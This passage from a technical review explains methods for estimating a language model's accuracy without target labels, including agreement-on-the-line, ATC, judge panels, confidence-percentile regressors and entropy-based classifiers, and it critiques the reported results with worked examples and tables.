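The simplest method counts how often two models give the same answer to unlabelled questions and uses this agreement rate as the accuracy estimate. The estimate is exact only if the models agree as often as they are right, which is roughly true of some image classifiers on data like their training data. The method does badly on other data. Li and colleagues found that its estimates were off by an average of 14.9 points on altered and newly collected images, the largest error of the methods they compared.

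Baek and colleagues use agreement less directly. When models' accuracy on new data is linearly related to their accuracy on old data, as it was on most of the image shifts they tested, agreement between pairs of models often follows nearly the same line. They can therefore use agreement to estimate the accuracy line without target labels.

The method starts with at least three models. For every pair, the user measures agreement on the source and on the target, then converts each rate with the function $\Phi^{-1}$, which maps a proportion to a position on a bell curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). The user fits a straight line through the converted rates,

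$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target agreement})=\alpha\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source agreement})+\beta,$$

and applies the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to a model's source accuracy. Suppose one pair agrees on 90% of source questions and 80% of target questions, and another on 70% and 57%. The line through these two points has $\alpha=0.88$ and $\beta=-0.28$. For a model with a source accuracy of 80%, $\Phi^{-1}(0.8)$ is 0.84, the line gives 0.46, and converting back gives an estimated target accuracy of 68%.

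Baek and colleagues call this version ALine-S. A second version, ALine-D, also uses the target agreements of the particular model. If $g_S$ and $g_T$ are the agreement rates of models $h$ and $h'$ on source and target, then, for models that fit the line,

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(a_T(h))+\Phi^{-1}(a_T(h'))}{2}=\Phi^{-1}(g_T)+\alpha\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(a_S(h))+\Phi^{-1}(a_S(h'))}{2}-\Phi^{-1}(g_S)\right).$$

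The user can measure every term on the right-hand side without target labels. Three models form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown target accuracies. With more models, there are more equations than unknowns, so the user looks for the accuracies that best fit the equations.

On eight image shifts where the lines were straight, ALine-D had an average error of 1.5 points, slightly better than the 1.9 of ATC, which needs only one model. The difference of confidences was off by 4.7 points and plain agreement by 5.7. ATC did worst on weak classifiers, whereas ALine-D was about equally accurate on weak and strong ones. Baek and colleagues also used snapshots from a single training run in place of separately trained models, with errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on two shifts.

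### Adapting the method to foundation models

The image classifiers had trained from scratch for many rounds, which gave them time to develop different weaknesses. Developers usually make light adjustments to a foundation model instead, which is a large model already trained on general data. Two copies adjusted from the same model may share most of their mistakes. If they do, they agree almost as often on the target as on the source, and the accuracy estimated from the agreement line hardly drops.

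Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tried three ways of making the copies differ. They shuffled the order of the training data, trained each copy on a different random tenth of the data, or gave each copy a different random starting point for its final layer, which turns the model's internal representation into an answer. Only varying the final layer's starting point reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line.

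Error here is a percentage of the true score, so an estimate of 63 for a true score of 60 has an error of 5%. The errors in percentage points are smaller. For small GPT-2 and OPT models adapted to SQuAD and tested on questions about Reddit posts, the error was 3.5% with random final layers, 9.6% with shuffled data and 13.9% with different subsets. On questions about Amazon reviews, the errors were 6.3%, 10.3% and 16.2%.

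They also combined models from different families, including OPT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Vicuna, with up to 7 billion parameters. On the language tasks, these models all followed the same line even though they had been trained on different text collections, whereas vision models trained on different data follow different lines. The table gives the errors for this mixed group, again as percentages of the true score. MNLI and SNLI test whether one sentence follows from another.

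| Source and target | ALine-S | ATC | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Plain agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD to new Wikipedia passages | 6.6 | 5.2 | 26.0 | 7.5 | 25.2 |
| SQuAD to New York Times | 1.8 | 4.0 | 26.0 | 2.8 | 23.5 |
| SQuAD to Reddit | 3.5 | 19.1 | 30.9 | 9.2 | 26.6 |
| SQuAD to Amazon reviews | 4.9 | 24.4 | 34.9 | 7.3 | 26.5 |
| MNLI to other genres | 0.4 | 12.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
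| MNLI to SNLI | 2.1 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 8.4 | 2.5 |

On the four SQuAD shifts, the confidence and agreement methods aren't fully comparable, because the three confidence methods estimate the share of exactly matching answers while the agreement methods can estimate the word-overlap score. Still, the difference of confidences did far better than average confidence on these shifts, which suggests that the models were overconfident by a similar amount on old and new passages.

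Saxena and colleagues left shifts out of their main comparison if the agreement line explained 95% or less of the variation. This rule is fair because a user could apply it without labels, but it means the main results come from cases that suit the method. ATC was more accurate than ALine-S on ten of the twelve image shifts they excluded. With random noise added to ImageNet photographs, for example, ATC's error was 13% and ALine-S's was 47%.

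The method worked only after fine-tuning on the source task, which is a more serious limitation for most users of language models. When the researchers tested snapshots of OLMo-7B from its general training on question answering, without fine-tuning, agreement followed no clear line. The text-to-SQL company would probably prompt an existing model, so it couldn't rely on these results. To use the method, it would first have to fine-tune several models on a labelled SQL dataset, and even then the evidence comes from other tasks, classification and short-answer question answering.

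### When models share their mistakes

Two models that are each right on 70% of questions can agree on anything from 40% to 100% of them. Agreement is lowest when they never miss the same question, because both are then right on 40% and they disagree on the rest. They agree on every question if they make exactly the same mistakes. Inferring accuracy from an agreement rate therefore requires an assumption about how the mistakes overlap.

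Fitting a line relaxes this assumption but doesn't remove it. In the example of the two companies, only Company B wants refunds subtracted from sales. If several models all write queries that ignore refunds, they all lose accuracy at Company B. But they agree with each other equally often at both companies, and the agreement line is equally straight at both, so the usual check for a bad fit doesn't detect the loss.

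Comparing a model with one of a different kind may reveal some mistakes that similar models share. Li and colleagues used CLIP, a general model trained on captioned images, to help estimate the accuracy of specialised image classifiers. Treating CLIP's predictions as the answer key gave an error of 10.3 points, worse than ATC's 8.5. Blending CLIP's predictions with the classifier's own and then applying a threshold like ATC's reduced the error to 6.5. But when they replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, the error was only 8.1 points, so most of the method's accuracy apparently comes from the threshold and the classifier's own confidence.

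Panels of models that judge one another's answers have the same weakness, although they aim only to rank the models. In *CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026), a pool of models writes test questions, answers them and scores the answers. The method gives more weight to judges that tend to agree with the rest of the panel and to questions that separate the models. On science and reasoning questions with known answers, the weighted ranking of thirteen models had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the true order, compared with 0.88 for a plain average of the scores. Adding a judge that scored at random left the weighted ranking's correlation at 0.95.

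The weighting fails when bad judges agree with each other. In a separate test with four competent judges, Apartsin and Aperstein added simulated judges that all made the same systematic error. Once there were five, they formed the majority, received all the weight and reversed the ranking. Apartsin and Aperstein recommend using judges from different companies, which makes a shared error less likely but can't rule it out, since the companies may have trained on much the same text.

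Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give a statistical version of this weighting. If models $i$ and $j$ have quality scores $s_i$ and $s_j$, the probability that judge $k$ prefers $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\gamma_k(s_i-s_j))},$$

where $\gamma_k$ measures how sharply the judge distinguishes good models from bad ones. In simulations where the judges differed in $\gamma_k$ but the analysis treated them as equal, the confidence intervals for the scores contained the true value less often as the number of comparisons grew. More data made the ranking more confident without removing its bias.

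A panel's comparisons can't be converted into an accuracy, because they don't fix a zero point or scale for the quality scores. In Xu and colleagues' equations, adding a constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, as does multiplying every score by a number and dividing every $\gamma_k$ by it. If that number is negative, the whole ranking reverses. Xu and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every $\gamma_k$ is positive, which means that no judge systematically prefers the worse model.

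### Why ATC's error ranges from 4 points to over 30

ATC is the most common baseline for learned evaluators. Its reported error varies so much that a new method can look excellent or mediocre depending on which figure its developers compare it with. The table covers the studies of language models that report ATC's error in percentage points.

| Study | Evaluated models | Source and target | ATC error (points) |
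|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Samples of the same dataset | 4.4 on average |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Different datasets | 3.0 to 9.6 on the eight pairs where ATC was the best method |
| Memoli Buffa and Del Corro | Nine open models, 3 to 20 billion parameters | Different science and mathematics benchmarks | Medians of 8 to 20, depending on the confidence score |
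| Fu and colleagues | OPT and LLaMA, 6.7 to 13 billion parameters | Different question-answering datasets | 20.3 to 37.6 |

At a true accuracy of 70%, the lowest average in the table is worth about 70 labels and the highest about one.

The choice of confidence score accounts for some of the range. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro ran ATC with 17 scores on the same answers, so only the score varied. The score based on the model's greatest uncertainty at any step of its answer gave a median error of 8 points. The total negative log-likelihood, which adds up how improbable each token was, gave 9. Dividing that total by the length of the answer raised the error to 17. One possible reason is that models write longer solutions to harder problems, so dividing by length removes information about difficulty. The best score can differ between tasks, however. When the same researchers tried to predict a judge's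 ratings of chatbot conversations, the totals were poor predictors and simple averages were the best.

In the SQuAD results, error also grows with the distance between source and target. Using the same models and the same kind of score throughout, Saxena and colleagues found that ATC's error was 4% of the true score for New York Times articles, 19% for Reddit and 24% for Amazon reviews. Miller and colleagues had found that models' scores dropped in the same order. The 4.4-point error that Hu and colleagues report is for the easiest case, where the dataset doesn't change. When they fitted methods on SQuAD and applied them to questions about Wikipedia pages from TriviaQA, even the best method was off by 26 points, so ATC must have been off by at least that much.

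Studies also differ in how they combine several source datasets. Fu and colleagues fitted a separate ATC threshold on each one, applied it to the target, and averaged the estimates. ATC's error was 11 to 27 points higher than the source average's in all twelve of their settings. If the model's confidences had the same distribution on every dataset, each threshold would return the accuracy of the dataset it came from, and the averaged estimate would equal the source average. The confidences must therefore have varied between datasets in ways that had little to do with accuracy.

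Such differences cause the largest errors when a model's confidences lie close together, as they may well for a model that is almost guessing. Suppose a model is right on 27% of source questions and its confidences are spread evenly between 0.30 and 0.40. The threshold is then 0.373. If the target confidences are spread evenly between 0.32 and 0.42, 47% of them exceed it, so a 2-point rise in confidence raises the estimated accuracy by 20 points. The difference-of-confidences method would raise it by only 2. Averaging over many sources helps if some thresholds are too high and others too low, but not if the target's confidences are unusual compared with those of every source. It also gives every source equal weight, however little it resembles the target.

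## Regression from whole-dataset features to accuracy

ATC and the other baselines apply a fixed rule to the model's confidences on the target dataset. A regressor can instead learn the rule from source datasets on which the model's accuracy is known. It takes features of a whole dataset, such as the distribution of the model's confidences, and outputs a single accuracy estimate. Fu and colleagues tried this on language models in 2023, and Hu and colleagues later compared it with several alternatives.

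### From confidences to a percentile vector

Fu and colleagues run the evaluated model on every question in a dataset and record a confidence score for each answer. They sort the $m$ scores from lowest to highest, $s_1\le s_2\le\dots\le s_m$, and take $d$ evenly spaced percentiles, which form the *confidence vector*. The $i$-th percentile is the score at position $im/d$ in the sorted list, interpolated between its two neighbours if that position is not a whole number. The vector has the same length for datasets of any size, so one regressor can handle them all.

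With $d=5$, the ten target confidences used earlier to compare the baselines are reduced to every second score, giving the vector (0.52, 0.59, 0.69, 0.80, 0.90). The ten source confidences become (0.57, 0.80, 0.87, 0.93, 0.98). The experiments used $d=20$ for MMLU, where many subjects have only about 100 questions, and $d=100$ elsewhere.

The vector contains nearly all the information that the confidence baselines use. Its mean is roughly the average confidence, and the share of its values above a threshold is roughly ATC's estimate. A regressor that ignores the vector can still return the source average. Through training, the regressor could therefore learn whichever of these rules works best on the source, or a better one. The vector leaves out the questions, so two datasets with the same distribution of confidences always get the same estimate.

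To train the regressor, Fu and colleagues ran each source dataset with many different prompts. Every combination of dataset and prompt gave one training pair, a confidence vector and the accuracy measured with that prompt. They tried three regressors:

- *3-NN* finds the three training pairs with the most similar vectors and averages their accuracies. If those accuracies are 58%, 62% and 66%, the estimate is 62%.
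- *XGBoost* builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors left by the trees before it.
- A *multilayer perceptron* (MLP) is a small neural network, here with two layers.

### Results on OPT and LLaMA

The study evaluated four models on 150 prompts from each of MMLU's 57 subjects and 60 prompts from each of 34 other datasets, which gives 42,360 observations. That total makes the evidence look larger than it is, because a regressor that must work on a new dataset learns mainly from differences between datasets, and there were only 91 datasets, counting each MMLU subject as one. Fu and colleagues also split these into three collections and analysed each separately. The smallest collection had 13 datasets of "closed-book" questions, which are factual questions that the model answers from memory, so each regressor for that collection learned from ten or eleven datasets.

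Fu and colleagues kept all the prompts for each dataset on the same side of the train-test split, which is essential for a fair test. However, they always trained and tested within the same collection, and some datasets in a collection were closely related. The multiple-choice collection, for example, includes the middle-school and high-school halves of the same reading exam. The results therefore show how well the method transfers to new datasets similar to those it was trained on.

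The table gives errors in percentage points of F1 word-overlap score for the closed-book questions and of accuracy for the rest. The best trained evaluator did at least as well as using the number of labelled target examples shown in the last column.

| Collection | Evaluated model | Best trained evaluator | Source average | Best other baseline | Labels matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | LLaMA-7B | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 32 |
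| MMLU | LLaMA-13B | 5.0 | 9.9 | 5.1 | 32 |
| MMLU | OPT-6.7B | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 32 |
| MMLU | OPT-13B | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 32 |
| Other multiple-choice | LLaMA-7B | 5.2 | 10.3 | 6.3 | 32 |
| Other multiple-choice | LLaMA-13B | 11.0 | 11.4 | 8.6 | 8 |
| Other multiple-choice | OPT-6.7B | 2.6 | 10.7 | 4.6 | 128 |
| Other multiple-choice | OPT-13B | 2.5 | 11.5 | 2.7 | 128 |
| Closed-book | LLaMA-7B | 6.3 | 11.6 | 31.8 | 16 |
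| Closed-book | LLaMA-13B | 8.1 | 13.1 | 31.8 | 8 |
| Closed-book | OPT-6.7B | 6.5 | 8.4 | 32.2 | 16 |
| Closed-book | OPT-13B | 5.8 | 18.0 | 30.3 | 16 |

The trained evaluator beat every baseline in eight of the twelve settings. The ACL Anthology abstract for Fu and colleagues' paper gives the number as seven, but the published paper gives eight, which matches the prediction errors in its table. XGBoost alone beat every baseline in the same eight settings, so the count does not depend on picking the best of three regressors after seeing the results.

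Some of these wins are less impressive than others. Two are by 0.2 points or less. Four are on the closed-book questions, where average confidence and temperature scaling don't apply, so the only baselines were the source average and ATC, which was off by more than 30 points. The source average's error of 18.0 for OPT-13B may be a misprint, because Fu and colleagues give 43.5% as their largest improvement over the best baseline, and going from 18.0 to 5.8 would be a 68% improvement.

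The source average did best in three of the four MMLU settings. The average of 40 labels saved per dataset comes from the last column. The two settings with 128 labels account for more than half of the total, and the other ten average 22.

The confidence vector predicted accuracy better than the model's final-layer activations, which Fu and colleagues averaged over each dataset and compressed to a shorter vector. Averaged over all settings and regressors, the error was 6.3 points with the confidence vector, 8.3 with the activations and 7.4 with both. Adding the activations probably hurt because a regressor trained on so few datasets can easily fit coincidental patterns. Using more unlabelled questions reduced the error. In the setting with the lowest error, it fell from 3.9 points with 200 questions to 2.6 with 1,000.

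The evaluator was much worse at comparing prompts. When Fu and colleagues used it to pick a prompt for each dataset, its choice beat the average prompt in only seven of the twelve settings and achieved about 16% of the best prompt's gain.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. OPT and the first LLaMA models date from 2022 and 2023, and Fu and colleagues left out models trained to follow instructions, partly because that training can damage calibration.

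### Hu and colleagues' benchmark

Hu and colleagues built AEBench to compare estimation methods on a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It covers ten datasets and twelve methods. Five of the methods need no regressor, and these include the source average, average confidence, temperature scaling and ATC. The other seven are features that a regressor turns into an estimate:

- the confidence vector
- the number of answers with confidence above a fixed cut-off, such as 0.8
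- the difference in word frequencies between two sets of questions
- four measures of uncertainty, including *entropy*, which is high when the model spreads probability over many options, and *margin*, the gap between the two most probable options

Hu and colleagues combined each feature with four regressors: linear regression, nearest neighbours, XGBoost and an MLP.

When source and target samples came from the same dataset, the best single-feature evaluators used linear regression and narrowly beat the source average, with an error of 3.4 points against 3.5. (The paper's text gives the lower error as 0.340, or 34 points, but its results table has 0.0340.) The small gain came mostly from CosmosQA, a test of commonsense reading, where entropy reduced the error from 3.4 to 2.3 points. On MMLU, entropy raised the error from 3.2 to 3.6. Hu and colleagues also tried all 120 ways of combining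 two to seven features. The best combination had an error of 3.36 points, which is probably slightly too low because it was chosen from the 120 by its test error.

There may have been little left to predict, because at an accuracy of 66%, chance alone produces an average error of 3.5 points in samples of about 120 questions. If the samples were roughly that size, an evaluator could improve on the source average only by detecting which samples happened to contain more questions the model could answer.

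### Training on one dataset and estimating another

Hu and colleagues then trained each evaluator on one dataset and applied it to another. They report 48 ordered source-target pairs, 42 among seven classification datasets and six among three reading-comprehension datasets. For the most extreme classification pair, CosmosQA to a summarisation dataset, the error rose from about 3.4 points to 24.9. They call this a 740% increase, but 24.9 is a little over seven times 3.4, so the increase is about 640%.

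The difference in accuracy between the two datasets explains almost all of this error. The model was right on 85.7% of CosmosQA and 60.7% of the summarisation dataset, so an evaluator that just returned the CosmosQA accuracy would be off by 25.0 points, compared with 24.9 for the best method in the benchmark.

Many of the successful transfers have the same explanation. In 22 of the 48 pairs, the model's accuracies on the two datasets differ by 5 points or less, and the reported errors for those pairs are all between 3.1 and 5.8. Hu and colleagues cite the low error from IMDB film reviews to Amazon reviews as a sign that similar content helps. But the model scored 65.7% on one and 62.1% on the other, and the best evaluator's error equals that 3.6-point difference, so this pair gives no evidence that the evaluator learned anything that carries over from film reviews to product reviews.

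The other 26 pairs are a harder test, with errors from 3.0 to 26.2 points and a median of 6.1. Some predictions were close even though accuracy fell sharply. Accuracy falls by 12.9 points from HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, to MMLU, and a linear regressor was off by only 3.2. It falls by 24.4 points from CosmosQA to MMLU, and ATC was off by 3.7. All four pairs that combine SQuAD with TriviaQA have errors of 20 points or more, even though both datasets ask the model to find answers in a text.

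Even these figures are too optimistic, because Hu and colleagues report only the method with the lowest error for each pair, and nobody can identify that method without the target's labels. To match these figures, a user whose labelled data are the IMDB reviews would have to choose a different method for each of the six possible targets: average confidence, the source average, ATC, and linear regression on each of three different features. Any fixed choice of method would do worse on average.

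Counting wins by type of regressor is also misleading. Linear regression won the most pairs, 20 of 48, which is partly why Hu and colleagues recommend it, but those wins are spread over six kinds of feature. The most successful combination, linear regression on margin, won seven pairs, while ATC won eight. The five methods without a regressor won 18 pairs, even though there were few of them compared with the at least 28 combinations of feature and regressor.

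### Neural networks that output zero

In the same-dataset comparison, the MLP had average errors of 70 to 78 points with every feature except the confidence vector. Hu and colleagues conclude that a simple network has trouble learning the relation between these features and accuracy. The errors suggest a fault in training. With entropy as the feature, they nearly equal the model's scores, as they would if the network output roughly zero for every sample. The error was 85.7 points on CosmosQA, where the model's accuracy was 85.7%. It was 61.1 on MMLU, where the accuracy was 61.3%, and 94.3 on SQuAD, where the score was 94.4%.

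Some of the outputs were impossible as accuracies. On the Wikipedia part of TriviaQA, one network was off by 101.7 points when the true score was 65.6%, so its estimates must have been around −36% or 167%.

A weak feature can't cause errors this large. A network that ignored its input and always predicted the average accuracy of its training samples would have matched the source average's error of 3.5 points. Training probably stopped too early, so these results shouldn't count as evidence against neural networks. Hu and colleagues say they took their settings from earlier work, including that of Fu and colleagues, who trained their MLP with a very small learning rate (0.00001) for at most 50 passes through the data. With a single number as input, a network trained that way might hardly move from its starting output, which is usually near zero. The confidence vector supplies many inputs,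 so the output can move faster, and the MLP that used it had ordinary errors of 3 to 5 points on the classification datasets.

### Why the two studies disagree about linear regression

Fu and colleagues left linear models out of their results because these models performed "much worse", while Hu and colleagues found that linear regression was the best choice. The difference probably comes from the features and the source data.

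Fu and colleagues trained their regressors on between ten and about 46 datasets, with 20 or 100 percentiles as input. Linear regression gives each percentile its own weight. Because neighbouring percentiles are almost identical and there are so few datasets, very different sets of weights fit about equally well. Some of these sets multiply small differences between percentiles by large numbers, which gives wild estimates on a new dataset. Hu and colleagues compared regressors on single features. Six of the seven features were one number each, so for those, linear regression had to learn only a slope and an intercept. If such a feature is uninformative, the slope is close to zero and the estimate is close to the source average.

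Hu and colleagues' results fit this explanation and agree with the other study's on the case both tested. Linear regression had a larger error with the confidence vector than with any other feature. That error was 3.9 points, compared with 3.4 for nearest neighbours and 3.6 for XGBoost using the same vector.

The regressors also differ in whether they can estimate accuracies outside the range found in the source. A nearest-neighbour estimate is an average of source accuracies, so it can never be lower than the lowest of them or higher than the highest, and XGBoost has nearly the same restriction. If the CosmosQA samples used for training had accuracies between, say, 80% and 92%, a nearest-neighbour regressor couldn't estimate 61%. A linear regressor can estimate values outside the source range, but it may still miss much of the change. Accuracy falls by 20.0 points from CosmosQA to IMDB,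 and a linear regressor on margin was off by 13.1, so it apparently predicted only about a third of the drop. Extrapolation can also fail because a slope learned from small differences within one dataset may not describe the differences between datasets.

A user can reduce the need for extrapolation by choosing source datasets on which the model's accuracy varies widely. The text-to-SQL company should collect many such labelled SQL datasets, because a thousand samples from one dataset mostly repeat the same information. If it has only a few datasets, it should summarise each in one or two numbers, but the confidence vector and XGBoost become reasonable once it has dozens of similar datasets.

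### Commercial model services

Customers of a commercial language model usually can't inspect its activations, but many services return the probabilities of the words in an answer. *Plug-and-Play Performance Estimation for LLM Services without Relying on Labeled Data* (Wang, Sui and colleagues, 2024) adapted the percentile method for such services. It uses percentiles of the answers' negative log-likelihood, the score that Fu and colleagues used for free text, and percentiles of the model's *perplexity* on the questions, which is high when the model assigns their wording a low probability. Perplexity may indicate whether a task resembles the model's training data.

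The "services" in the experiments were five small open models, which answered questions from 13 free-text tasks with 50 different prompts each. The table gives the error, in F1 points, of the best of four regressors.

| Evaluated model | Answer likelihood only | Likelihood and perplexity | Source average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 6.6 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.1 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| OPT-6.7B | 6.2 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
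| Phi-2 | 7.3 | 5.4 | 8.6 |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 6.8 | 4.0 | 5.8 |

With answer likelihood alone, the trained evaluator did worse than the source average on three of the five models. With perplexity added, it did better on all five, although the addition made no difference for OPT-6.7B. The full method estimated accuracy about as well as labelling roughly 16 to 32 examples per task. Wang and colleagues also used the estimates to choose a model and prompt for each task, which raised performance by up to 21% over a random choice.

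The gain from perplexity may come from leakage between folds. Wang and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation but don't specify whether all the prompts for one task stayed in the same fold. If they didn't, the regressor was trained on the target task's scores with other prompts. Perplexity depends heavily on the wording of the questions, so it could then have identified the task and let the regressor reproduce a score from the training data. A test on entirely new tasks would show whether this explains the gain. Calculating perplexity also requires the probabilities of the customer's own words, which aren't available from a service that returns probabilities only for its answers.

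### The spread of a model's predictions

Percentile vectors describe the whole distribution of confidences, but the spread of that distribution alone may be informative. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) asked four models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict one column of a table from the others, such as whether a patient has a disease. They created 316 tasks from 31 tables by varying which column the model had to predict. They measured performance by AUROC, which here compares positive cases with negative ones rather than right answers with wrong ones.

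The distribution of a model's predictions on unlabelled rows was a strong signal of its performance on the task, and a more reliable one than the model's rating of its own skill from a task description. One reason to look at the spread of the predictions is that models sometimes fail by giving nearly the same probability for every row. Ren and colleagues also found that on many tasks a model's probabilities were consistently too high or too low. A constant shift changes the average prediction but not the spread.

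Ren and colleagues' results also suggest that choosing source data by subject can be unreliable. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in AUROC was between tables, and the other 81% was between tasks on the same table. A model that predicts one column of a medical table well may therefore fail on another. This is partly because some columns are harder for any method to predict. When they divided each score by that of an XGBoost model trained on labelled rows, the share of variation between tables rose to 53%.

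### Regression without the model's answers

Some regressors use information about the task and past results, as the early work on translation did. *DA-Pred* (Afzal, Matthes and Fabbri, 2025) trains regression models on summarisation results from subjects with plenty of labelled data, then predicts how performance will change in subjects with little. Other regressors describe a target by its statistical distance from the source. Pham and colleagues extend this approach to new models.

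Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, predicted scores using only a written description of the benchmark, so the method works before anyone has written the questions. They collected 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o and paired each with a description of the task, with the dataset's name and all results removed. They converted the descriptions into numerical vectors and trained nearest-neighbour and XGBoost regressors on them. On scores from 2025 papers, these regressors were off by 21.2 and 21.4 points, hardly better than the 23.0 from always guessing the mean score. Evidently, benchmarks with similar descriptions often differ in difficulty.

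GPT-5, which read the same descriptions but wasn't trained on the scores, was off by 14.8 points. It did about as well on papers published after its training data ended as on earlier ones, so it probably wasn't just remembering published results. In a small trial, seven doctoral students had an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the mean on the same questions. A prediction that is off by 15 points is only about as accurate as an estimate from six or seven labeled examples, but Park and colleagues found GPT-5 more useful for ranking tasks by difficulty. When two parts of the same benchmark differed in difficulty, it identified the harder one much more often than chance, and more often still when the difference was large.

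## Averaging per-answer predictions made from output probabilities

A regressor that works on whole datasets has few distinct examples to learn from, but the same datasets may contain thousands of marked answers that can train a predictor of single answers. In Entropy Sentinel, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro average the predictions of such a classifier, which uses only the probabilities the model produced while writing each answer.

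### From token probabilities to an estimate

At each step of an answer, Entropy Sentinel measures how uncertain the model is about the next token by the entropy of its probabilities. Many commercial services return the probabilities of at most the top 20 tokens, so the formula is

$$H_t=-\sum_{i=1}^{20}p_{t,i}\ln p_{t,i},$$

where $p_{t,i}$ is the probability of the $i$-th most likely token at step $t$. For Phi-3.5-Mini, using the full vocabulary instead made almost no difference to how well the statistics separated right answers from wrong ones.

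Suppose the text-to-SQL model writes part of a query in four tokens. For the first and last, it gives one token a probability of 1, so the entropy is 0. For the second, it gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, so the entropy is $-0.9\ln0.9-0.1\ln0.1=0.33$. For the third, it gives two column names a probability of 0.5 each, so the entropy is 0.69. The total entropy is 1.02, the maximum 0.69 and the mean 0.25. If the model then adds four tokens, each with a probability of 1, the total and maximum stay the same but the mean halves.

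Entropy Sentinel summarises each answer in up to 17 numbers. Ten describe how the entropies are distributed: the mean, the maximum, the standard deviation, five percentiles and two measures of shape. Another is the total entropy. The other six use only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, and some of these are the same quantity on different scales.

No single statistic worked best for every model and benchmark. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the maximum entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.92 for Qwen3-4B but only 0.54 for Qwen3-8B. For GPT-OSS-20B on the same problems, the total negative log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.91, while the average per token had 0.41, worse than guessing. The total is the average multiplied by the answer's length, so most of the signal must have come from length. Answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, and some of the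 longest may have been wrong because they were cut off.

The statistics also depend on the prompt, the answer format and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro advise retraining the classifier whenever these settings change. So the text-to-SQL company would need to run the model on the labelled source datasets with the same settings it uses for its own questions.

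### Results on ten benchmarks

The main experiment used nine open models and ten benchmarks, from school word problems to olympiad questions. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro used every combination of one to four benchmarks as the source, 385 in all. For each combination, they trained classifiers on 80% of the source answers and estimated accuracy on all the other benchmarks.

They picked two source pairs in advance. One combines very easy and very hard questions (GSM8K and OlympiadBench), and the other combines two benchmarks of medium difficulty (MATH and SciBench). For both pairs, the classifier was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and its inputs were the ten distribution statistics.

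| Evaluated model | MAE, easy and hard source (points) | MAE, middling source (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 3 | 9 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 7 | 12 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8 | 13 |
| Qwen3-4B | 8 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 13 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15 | 19 |

The average error is 8.7 percentage points for the first pair and 13.7 for the second. At a true accuracy of 50%, estimates made from about 21 and 8 labeled examples, respectively, would have the same average errors. The estimates closely tracked differences between benchmarks, and their correlations with true accuracy ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. But correlation is unaffected by errors that shift or compress all the estimates together. For GPT-OSS-20B, the middling pair gave a higher correlation than the other pair (0.94 against 0.83) but also a larger error.

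The results for the easy and hard pair are probably better than a user should expect. That pair was the best of all 45 possible pairs, and one of its targets, GSM-Symbolic, consists of GSM8K problems with the names and numbers changed. A constant guess couldn't produce such high correlations, but the study doesn't report the error of the source average, so it is unclear how many points of error the classifier removed.

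### The effect of source difficulty

Adding source benchmarks reduced the error. The table gives the range of the nine models' median errors, along with the best and worst source sets of each size.

| Source benchmarks | Median errors (points) | Best set | Worst set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 27 | OlympiadBench: 12.9 | LiveMathBench: 26.9 |
| 2 | 9 to 21 | GSM8K, OlympiadBench: 8.7 | GPQA, LiveMathBench: 25.9 |
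| 3 | 7 to 18 | GPQA, GSM8K, OlympiadBench: 8.7 | GPQA, LiveMathBench, MatSciBench: 21.6 |
| 4 | 6 to 16 | GPQA, GSM8K, MatSciBench, OlympiadBench: 8.6 | GPQA, LiveMathBench, MatSciBench, SciBench: 19.1 |

The extra answers in larger sets can't be the main reason for the improvement, because the best pair did as well as the best set of four and far better than the worst. The worst sets all contain only hard benchmarks. With three source benchmarks, the error was lowest when the evaluated model got 40% to 65% of the source questions right, and higher when the source was much easier or much harder.

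Label shift would produce this pattern. Let $m_1$ be the average prediction for right answers and $m_0$ the average for wrong ones, and suppose both stay the same from source to target. As Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, sets out, the average prediction on a target with accuracy $a_T$ is then $m_1a_T+m_0(1-a_T)$. If the classifier is calibrated on a source with accuracy $a_S$, this can be rewritten as

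$$\hat a=a_S+(m_1-m_0)(a_T-a_S).$$

Unless the classifier is perfect, $m_1-m_0$ is less than 1, so the estimate moves only part of the way from the source accuracy to the target accuracy.

For example, suppose 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong answers have low entropy, and the classifier's only input is whether entropy is low. If half the source answers are right, it learns to predict 0.8 for low entropy and 0.2 for high entropy. The average prediction is then $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=0.68$ for right answers and 0.32 for wrong ones. On a target with 90% accuracy, the estimate is only $0.68\times0.9+0.32\times0.1$, or about 64%. The table below gives the same calculation for other sources and targets.

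| Source accuracy | Estimate when the truth is 10% | When it is 50% | When it is 90% | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 17% | 23% | 33 |
| 50% | 36% | 50% | 64% | 17 |
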